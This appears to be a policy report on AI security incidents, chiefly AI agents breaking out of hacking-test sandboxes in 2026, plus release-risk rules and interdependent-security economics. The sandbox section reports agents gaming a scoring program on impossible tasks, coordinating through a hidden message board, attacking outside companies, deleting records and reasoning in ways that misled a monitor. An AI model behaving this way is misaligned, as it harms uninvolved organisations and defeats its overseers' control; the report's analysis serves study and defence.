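| Narrow, short-lived keys | Would only limit the damage | Probably, at Trivy or LiteLLM | Would have prevented or shortened the misuse |
| Coordinated disclosure | Yes, where maintainers acted | No | No |

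Pinning, which means fixing each component to a specific version, has the clearest record of protecting users. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image used pinned components, and its users escaped the attack. But pinning to a version label isn't always enough, because attackers can move the label to malicious code, as they did with Trivy's. PyPI therefore recommends lock files, which record a digital fingerprint of each component so that the installer rejects an altered one.

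A developer can also set a cooldown, so that its systems ignore any package version published in, for example, the last three days. That would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were removed long before three days had passed. The same campaign compromised another package, Telnyx, and a cooldown would have blocked those versions too, as they were available for less than four hours. But cooldowns and pins also delay fixes. A company that pinned an old version of SGLang would have kept its pickle flaws after version 0.5.10 fixed them. PyPI advises developers to scan for known flaws as well, so that they can install urgent security updates without waiting.

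The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, so a missing signature would have alerted users whose software checked for one, unless the attackers had also stolen the signing key. LiteLLM now signs its ready-to-run images. Signatures would not have helped with ShadowMQ, because the maintainers published the flawed code themselves and would have signed it.

Better control of keys could have interrupted the LiteLLM attack in two places. Trivy's token still worked three weeks after it was stolen, but wouldn't have if it had been set to expire within a day. LiteLLM could also have kept its publishing passwords away from the scanner, which didn't need them. Both LiteLLM and Telnyx have since adopted PyPI's system of temporary publishing credentials. An attacker inside the build system during a release could still use such a credential, but couldn't save it for later.

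The API key in Anthropic's case needed similar limits. If it had worked only from its owner's servers, the thieves could not have used it from their own machines. If it had expired daily, they could have used it for a day at most instead of three weeks, unless they could return to the supplier for the next key. Giving each supplier a separate key with a low spending limit would make unusual use easier to notice, and the owner could cancel one key without interrupting everything else. These restrictions take some work to maintain, which may be why companies often leave powerful keys in place for years.

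Coordinated disclosure means telling maintainers about a flaw privately and giving them time to fix it before the public, including attackers, learns of it. It worked well with Meta, Nvidia and Modular. With SGLang, CERT/CC waited 46 days after its April warning and then published the flaw before it was fixed, so that users could at least restrict access to their servers. A private waiting period would have been harmful in the LiteLLM case, because the malware was already stealing passwords and users needed a public warning at once.

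Disclosure can also miss copies, because a researcher who reports a flaw to vLLM has no automatic way to find every project that copied the same file. Oligo Security had to search for them one by one. Projects could make this easier by recording where they copied code from and checking the original for later security fixes. SGLang had already done the first of these by naming vLLM at the top of the file.

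## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Criminals carried out the attacks on LiteLLM and Mercor, but the intruders who broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Nobody had told them to attack the site. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had also broken into outside organisations during tests with Irregular, the security company that had assessed GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

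Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to find out how dangerous it is. They switch off its usual filters to measure its full ability, then have it attack practice targets in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from real systems. If the sandbox fails, a skilled hacking agent without those filters can reach companies that have nothing to do with the test.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

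OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask a model to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and that some of these may be impossible. Most of the problematic behavior came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with stronger safeguards.

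Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

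The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for a way to get a passing score without solving it. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that they were trying to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, think they were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. In that reasoning, the agents also acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside the task.

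Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented much of this, but a developer can't rely on every task being solvable. OpenAI admits that, at the scale of its training, small faults make some tasks impossible to complete as intended. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around such obstacles improperly.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

| Date (2026) | Event |
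|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet, and an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
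| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

The clearest evidence of a safety lapse is OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, when it already knew that its agents had taken over part of the system meant to contain them. It repaired the flaws it had found, but the agents found another one a day later. Staff had noticed the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand its importance when they approved the repairs in July.

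OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its own role only after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's systems, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended.

The test lacked several safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. OpenAI had to leave out the filters that block hacking in order to measure hacking. But it could have kept a monitor that stopped agents only when they acted outside the test, which need not have hidden any of their skill.

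The record of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7–13 July, so their investigation largely excluded the decisions that let the attack happen. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the METR and Redwood report. The two groups took no payment and wrote that they had marked any important removals, so their account of the attack itself deserves more trust than a company's account of its own failure.

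### What the attack did to Hugging Face's users

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords for several internal services. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and that its published software was clean. It hadn't yet finished checking private customer data, and it advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution.

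*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, according to which the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. The agents also read some technical records of searches on the dataset server.

The harm to the owners of those five datasets went beyond having their data read. According to OpenAI, agents copied some private data into public repositories, in at least one case after encrypting it. They also used access keys that several Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and launched much of the attack from a system that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. The Hugging Face users and the Modal customer had been careless with security, but they had no part in OpenAI's test.

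On 13 July the agents altered a private copy of some Hugging Face source code and proposed adding the change to the company's software. The proposal was closed before the change reached any users. Developers around the world rely on Hugging Face, so malicious code in its software could have reached many of them, as the altered version of LiteLLM did.

Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, replace passwords and reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the agents, partly using GLM-5.2. Flaws in how it processed uploaded datasets had helped the agents get in, and it has since fixed them. Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion.

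### Who ran the tests that Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's technical report places the Hugging Face attack in OpenAI's own test environment, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described its incident with Irregular as a separate one. Some press reports, including eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, treat the Hugging Face attack as one of the Irregular incidents.

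The testing firm Irregular tests unreleased models for several of the largest AI developers. Meta said that a configuration error by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model unintended internet access, and that the model then broke into an outside company's systems. Google has confirmed that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar explanations for what their models did.

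Anthropic's case is the best documented. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems, at three organisations. Another company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and Anthropic had written the prompt, which told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The environments were connected to the internet, but neither company knew this, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between them.

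Anthropic and Irregular both had a part in the tests, but neither Anthropic in its July account nor Irregular in its own said which of them was supposed to block the connection. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs more closely. Anthropic also could have told Claude which systems were part of the exercise, but its prompt set no limits on where to look.

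In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

| Model | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems after it failed to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
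| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, then stopped |

The July report mentioned the data that Opus 4.7 accessed but not the records it deleted. The new incident dates from January and the earliest in the July report from April, so unintended internet access went unnoticed on and off for about six months. Two of the affected organisations told Anthropic that they hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

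### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, concentrates on one test, in which a model plays an employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and missed a little-known real website with the same name. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models from several developers targeted the real site, which was poorly protected.

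Irregular says it typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. It says the incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps. Its monitoring helped little because every log of a hacking test is full of suspicious activity.

Even at a rate that low, an intrusion becomes likely over enough runs. If a round of testing has 5,000 runs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an intrusion, the chance of at least one intrusion is about 39%. Over five such rounds it is about 92%. These figures assume independent runs and would be lower if the intrusions were concentrated in a few badly designed tests. But a firm that tests models for several developers does so many runs that it has to plan for rare failures.

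Irregular also wrote that all the later disclosures concerned the "same underlying issue" as Anthropic's, and that this issue came from a single test scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, which says the first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The incidents may all have involved open internet access, but fixing one fictional name would not have prevented the others. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts complained of unanswered questions and that Irregular didn't say how many incidents there had been.

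### Consequences for other developers and their tests

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the research model and every model derived from it. A person who spoke to Semafor said Irregular had cut off internet access in all its tests and didn't plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain models. The cutoff also made tests less realistic for developers whose models had never left a sandbox.

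Suspending tests is the right response to an open connection, but the developer then can't measure the model's hacking ability. It has to either postpone the release or go ahead knowing less about the danger.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

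Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude seemed to mistake the real internet for part of a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the evidence that its targets were real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original incident but continued in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless.

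This makes a testing firm's mistakes more dangerous, because a developer can't count on the model to stop when the sandbox fails. In a recreated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. One type of automated monitor that Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real.

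Outside investigators have not yet tested these conclusions. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. The scope of this investigation is much broader than what METR was given at OpenAI.

### Why developers share a testing firm

Few people know how to build a convincing imitation of a company's network and judge how well an AI agent attacks it. A firm that does this for several developers gets more practice than any one of them would. Anthropic says outside partners give it an independent opinion and more varied tests than it could build alone. Sharing a tester also makes results comparable. Irregular's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models, for example, would be much less informative if each developer had designed its own test.

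A shared tester can also fix a fault for all its customers at once. Irregular disabled the affected test after Anthropic raised the problem, so no customer had to find and repair its own copy.

But a shared test, like a shared base model, exposes everyone who uses it to the same fault. Models from several leading developers attacked the website with the unlucky name. And if a shared tester misses a certain kind of attack, several companies may release models without knowing that their models are good at it.

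This is a reason to use more than one tester for important decisions, not to give up outside testing, because the largest of these attacks resulted from OpenAI running ExploitGym on its own infrastructure. A developer could have one firm test every model, so that the results can be compared, and have another firm test the models that seem most dangerous in separately built environments. This would not help if both firms rented the same environment.

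### Separate networks

The simplest precaution is to run hacking tests on a network with no route to the internet. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened on such a network. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that this was a matter of "basic control measures".

Irregular objects that a test without internet access can underestimate a model, because real attackers use the internet. This is a fair point for some tests, but a tester can copy the necessary websites and software into the sandbox or allow a short list of outside addresses. Unrestricted internet access is hard to justify for a model without safeguards. The UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the model took unauthorised actions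 in that test too.

Removing an agent's direct connection to the internet isn't enough to isolate it. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection, but they shared an internal service that did, and the service had flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI now plans its defences assuming that any one part may fail. Each test should also have its own copies of the services it needs, because shared services let agents in different tests find one another.

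### Checks by a second party

Before each round of tests, someone other than the firm that built the environment should try to reach an outside address from inside it. This check takes minutes and would very likely have exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests. It wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through a flaw that an ordinary check would have missed. Developers therefore also need to watch the network during tests.

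Such monitoring can be easier than Irregular suggests. If a test should have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a fault, and detecting it doesn't require the hard work of telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones by reading a model's commands. Anthropic had to search about 481 million old transcripts for signs of such connections, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. A network alarm could have revealed the problem at the first connection.

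The second party should also look up every invented company name shortly before the test, because somebody may have registered it since the last test. Contracts could require these checks. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026) advises companies that buy AI models to ask who tests the models, what limits apply to the test network and who pays if something goes wrong. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before testing its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

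### Telling other developers quickly

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. These incidents might have gone unnoticed for much longer without OpenAI's disclosure, since the two victims Anthropic had reached did not know about them.

Anthropic was slower to take the next step, telling Irregular and trying to contact the three victims on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. Those days included a weekend, and a company needs some time to check its facts. But other developers used the same tests, and a short warning on the first day would have let Irregular pause the tests while Anthropic worked out the details.

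Irregular was in the best position to warn everyone, but it waited to publish its account until the affected customers had commented. A testing firm has to respect its customers' confidentiality, or they won't show it unreleased models. Contracts could still require the firm to tell all its customers about a dangerous fault within a day, without naming the customer whose model revealed it.

Early warnings are often incomplete. Anthropic's first report missed an incident, left out the deleted records and was too favorable to its models, but it still prompted useful checks elsewhere. METR argues for detailed independent investigations of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It suggests publishing the results of narrower investigations first, so that other developers get the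 basic facts in time to act on them.

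## How risk adds up over successive releases

Irregular could cut the internet connection that let models out of its tests, but no developer can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. A company therefore has to judge how much danger a model would add before publishing it. Companies usually do this by comparing the model with what people can already get. This comparison can make every release in a long series look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

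### The case for judging a release by what it adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that critics should look at an open model's marginal risk, meaning how much it increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, withholding a model protects nobody if it repeats facts about a dangerous virus that are also on Wikipedia.

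Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, estimates how much of this harm happens without open models, and assesses how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then estimates what open models add and how easily defenders could respond, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for decades, defenders could use them too, and there was no known case of criminals automating the search successfully with an open model. They found considerable marginal risk in sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 of them. But someone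 could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and then share it with people who had no skill.

The first of these findings is out of date. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically, but anyone can now download GLM-5.3, which is good at building exploits. This is a reason to repeat the analysis with current models, though it doesn't count against the method.

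The method also helps expose weak arguments. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but doesn't by itself show that open models make society less safe. They also acknowledged that the method can't settle whether to publish a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risk.

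### How small increases compound

Bengio and colleagues accept that marginal risk is a useful measure but warn that small increases can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable. The previous year's edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares this to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly coming to the boil.

Suppose that criminals using AI carry out 100 serious attacks a year, and that governments accept any release that raises the current number by no more than 5%. Twenty developers then release one model each, and every model raises the number by 5%.

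| Releases so far | Attacks per year | Increase since the start | Attacks added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 128 | 28% | 6.1 |
| 10 | 163 | 63% | 7.8 |
| 15 | 208 | 108% | 9.9 |
| 20 | 265 | 165% | 12.6 |

The total after twenty releases is 100 × 1.05^20, or about 265. Every developer passed the test because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, even though the last model added more than twice as many attacks as the first.

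The increases might also be too small to notice. Nobody can predict to within 5% how many attacks a new model will cause, so all twenty developers could honestly report that they had found no clear increase.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how much the choice of comparison matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. So gpt-oss added little to what was available. But the best models in the test, some of them open, were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Someone who looked only at the first comparison could miss how capable freely available models had become. (A high score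 on such a test doesn't mean that a model could guide an amateur through real laboratory work.)

The order of release affects the result too. If two companies have equally capable models, the first to publish is responsible for the whole increase in risk and the second for none. A developer that wants a favourable assessment can wait for a less careful rival to publish first.

A developer may not even have to wait for its rivals to publish their models. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical alternatives, although their example is a restricted release of the same model. A developer could stretch this to include models it expects its rivals to publish soon. Two companies could then release dangerous models on the same day, each arguing that the other's release made its own harmless.

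### What the example assumes

The example assumes that every release adds to the risk, that nobody stops using the older models and that defences never improve. It also treats each increase as a percentage of the current total. That would be realistic if each new model made every attacker a little more productive, but not if each model only enabled a few new attackers.

The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If each release added 1% instead of 5%, the total would rise by only 22%. If half of the releases merely duplicated existing models, it would rise by 63%. If each release added five attacks a year regardless of the current total, the total would double to 200 attacks a year without any compounding, so the objection doesn't depend on exponential growth.

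No one knows whether real releases resemble any of these cases, because there is no reliable count of the attacks that particular models have made possible. The example shows that a rule can fail even when everyone obeys it, but it isn't evidence that AI risk has risen by 165% or any other amount.

### Fixed baselines and cumulative limits

The 2025 report proposes that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk is tolerable, then measure how much each release adds. A rule can do this in two simple ways. It can compare every release with a fixed baseline, meaning the situation at one chosen date, or it can set a cumulative limit on the total risk.

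| Rule | Releases allowed | Attacks per year at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 5% of the current number | 20 | 265 |
| Each release may add 5% of the original number | 20, if each adds no more than 5 attacks | 200 |
| The total may not exceed 150 | 8 | 148 |

The fixed baseline slows the increase but doesn't stop it, because the developer can make any number of releases. Only the cumulative limit stops the increase. The ninth release would exceed that limit by bringing the total to 155, so the developer would have to make the model safer or keep it closed.

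OpenAI already uses fixed baselines for some purposes. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe risks, meaning those that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches one of the framework's thresholds for "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI therefore can't classify a model as less capable just because DeepSeek has published one that gives the same help.

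A fixed baseline has a drawback, however. Suppose a twenty-first developer has a model that is no better than the twentieth's. It looks dangerous compared with 2021, but blocking it would prevent hardly any attacks and deprive honest users of a useful model. A fixed baseline is therefore suited to deciding how much caution the situation calls for, and marginal risk to estimating what withholding a particular model would achieve.

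A cumulative limit is harder to run than a limit on each release. Somebody has to track the total risk across all companies and countries, and later developers will complain that their models are proportionally no worse than the first. Developers would also have a reason to publish quickly, before others used up the allowance.

Nobody keeps such a count, although partial versions exist. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports that quantify the combined risk from all its deployed models. These reports cover accumulation within one company, but in the example each of the twenty models came from a different developer, so the trend would not have appeared in any company's own report.

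Tse and colleagues also accept that small increases compound. They ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress has changed the right threshold for release, but they set no cap. They also recommend lighter testing for open models that are well behind the best closed ones. A developer that released a model as capable as GLM-5.2 every year could therefore justify less testing each time, because closed models would have improved. The framework's "red lines", outcomes that Tse and colleagues consider unacceptable in any circumstances, should eventually prevent the release of more capable models if developers apply them.

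### Why old weights can become more dangerous

A cumulative limit would also have to account for models that are already public. Since nobody can recall them, each release adds to a stock of available models that rarely shrinks.

Open models that have already been released can also become more dangerous, even if no new ones come out. OpenAI treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep developing better tools and fine-tuning methods. For example, an open model might complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks when its developer tests it, and 25% two years later with the same weights but better software around it. Repeating the tests would only help the developer warn people and be more careful with the next model.

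At any time, the danger depends mostly on the best model that a given criminal can obtain and afford to run, so the risks from successive releases don't simply add up. A criminal with one excellent hacking model gains little from owning ten worse ones. But that model can only be replaced by a better one, so if a developer publishes something too dangerous, making later releases safer won't undo the mistake.

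### Better defences and the disuse of old models

Old models become less important as people move to new ones. A model from 2023 writes worse code and knows nothing about recent software, so most attackers would rather use something newer. There seems to be no good evidence of how quickly people who misuse models switch.

Some old models may stay in use for a long time. Small ones are attractive because, unlike GLM-5.2, they run on an ordinary gaming computer. If developers start to filter dangerous biology out of their training data, a model that predates the filtering could become more attractive to somebody who wants that knowledge. Better safeguards on new models would then protect less than their developers expected.

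Defences are the more promising way to offset this risk, because they can work against every model at once. If a company repairs a flaw in its web browser, criminals can no longer exploit it against anyone who installs the update, whether the criminals use GLM-5.3, an old Llama model or no AI at all. AISI also notes that open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to make such repairs.

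In the example with 100 attacks, suppose better defences prevent 5% of all attacks after each release. The number then falls slightly, to about 95 after twenty releases. If defences prevent only 3% each time, it rises to about 144. A small difference in how fast defences improve can therefore determine whether a series of releases makes people less safe.

Open models can strengthen defences too, as Hugging Face found with GLM-5.2, but defences may not keep up everywhere. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. Industry-linked initiatives had promised tens of millions of dollars for this work, whereas private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Developers also bear only part of the harm their models cause, so they have too little reason to fund other people's protection.

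### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

A release can also change the rules that other developers set for themselves. It is usually hard to prove that one company's carelessness lowered another's standards, but OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their policies that their precautions may depend on what competitors do.

Under its framework, if another company releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in the relevant capability area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

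There is a reasonable argument for this clause. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience security researchers and biologists without stopping many attacks. A company that loosens its rules openly, and has to explain why, is also better than one that does so in secret.

But the clause has the weakness of any marginal-risk test. OpenAI would ask whether its change added much risk to what the rival had already added. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also relative. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and a rival's model scored 2, OpenAI could drop from 9 to 3 and still meet that requirement. A third company with a similar clause could then cite either of them to justify weakening its own safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

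Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. This is part of the ordinary review, and the framework doesn't require a special announcement if a rival's model changes the decision.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 version of the framework to the Astra model. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, so the clause may change.

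It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used the clause. GLM-5.3 may have created the situation the clause describes, since the model was good at building exploits and Anthropic's testers usually got around its safeguards. But OpenAI's August statement mentions no such adjustment and describes stricter requirements. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, and it estimated that the extra monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

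These decisions show that OpenAI doesn't automatically follow the least careful developer. But OpenAI made them after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and when its newest models were unusually good at hacking. The company could find it harder to keep paying for the extra monitoring if the memory of the attack fades and a competitor does without such monitoring.

### Anthropic's competitor conditions

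Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent of OpenAI's framework, in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company had committed to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's argument that if it slowed down to add protections and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead. Anthropic would then lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Anthropic also argued that its old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause.

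The second argument is convincing, because a policy that discourages a company from admitting danger can make everyone less safe. The first is more troubling. Every developer can think itself more responsible than its rivals, and if each treats that as a reason not to slow down, none will. Anthropic may be right about its own intentions, but competitors can't verify them and can make the same argument.

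Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change was smaller than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

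Anthropic (2026) has since revised the policy several times, reaching version 3.3 on 26 May. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this is much weaker than an obligation to pause. As with OpenAI, it isn't clear whether Anthropic has ever relied on its competitor conditions to go ahead with a model it would otherwise have held back.

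Either company could limit the effect of a careless rival by naming minimum safeguards that it would keep whatever others did. OpenAI's capability thresholds already use fixed dates, and its minimum safeguards could too. A company with such a minimum would still risk losing customers to developers without one, which Anthropic says it wanted to avoid. A minimum would be much easier to keep if the law imposed it on all developers.

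## Rules for those who make a model and those who build on it

A developer that spends heavily on security can still lose data through a careless supplier, as may have happened to Mercor's customers. That risk makes the developer's own precautions less valuable and may discourage it from taking them. Economists studied this problem long before it arose in AI, and their models help show which rules would make developers more careful.

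### When precautions pay only if others take them

The main example in *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen. Two AI developers that share software or data are in a similar position.

Suppose a developer that takes no precautions causes itself a loss L with probability p. If the other developer takes no precautions either, its lapse causes the first developer the same loss with probability q. Precautions cost c and remove all the risk from a developer's own lapses. The table shows one developer's expected cost if p = 0.1, q = 0.4, L = 100 and c = 8.

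| | Other developer takes precautions | Other developer takes none |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 8 | 8 + 40 = 48 |
| Takes none | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 |

Precautions cost a developer 8. They save it pL, or 10, if the other developer also takes them, but only p(1 − q)L, or 6, if the other doesn't. Each developer therefore does best by matching the other, so there are two stable outcomes. Each pays 8 if both take precautions and 46 if neither does.

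Precautions are worth less when a developer's partner is careless, because the partner may cause the loss anyway. This assumes that the loss can occur only once. Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended that assumption to a wider class of risks in *You Only Die Once*. It fits a stolen trade secret, which thieves can publish only once, but two separate break-ins can also do twice the damage. If losses added up, a careless developer with a careless partner would expect to lose 50 instead of 46. Precautions would then save 10 whatever the partner did, and both developers would take them.

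The problem can get much worse with more developers. Kunreuther and Heal also consider a computer network in which one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same numbers, precautions are worth 6 to a developer with one careless partner, about 1.3 to a developer with four, and only 0.1 to a developer with nine. In the airline version, a dangerous bag can reach only one other airline, and the value stays between 6 and 6.7 however many airlines there are. A compromised software package such as LiteLLM is more like the infected machine, because it can reach many companies at once.

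A small fine could solve the two-developer problem. With any fine above 2, a developer would take precautions even if its partner didn't. Both would then take them, nobody would pay the fine, and each developer's expected cost would fall from 46 to 8. In practice a regulator doesn't know p, q or L, so it would have to guess the size of the fine. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public, such as the losses of Mercor's contractors. A company counts those losses only if a court, a regulator or its customers make it.

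### How a weak rule on the downstream firm can backfire

The two firms in the baggage model are alike, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a general-purpose developer and a downstream firm that adapts its model. The paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

The developer first chooses how safe to make the model, and the downstream firm can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either firm or both. The table applies the paper's formulas, assuming the firms split the revenue equally.

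| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by downstream firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 on downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 1 on downstream firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
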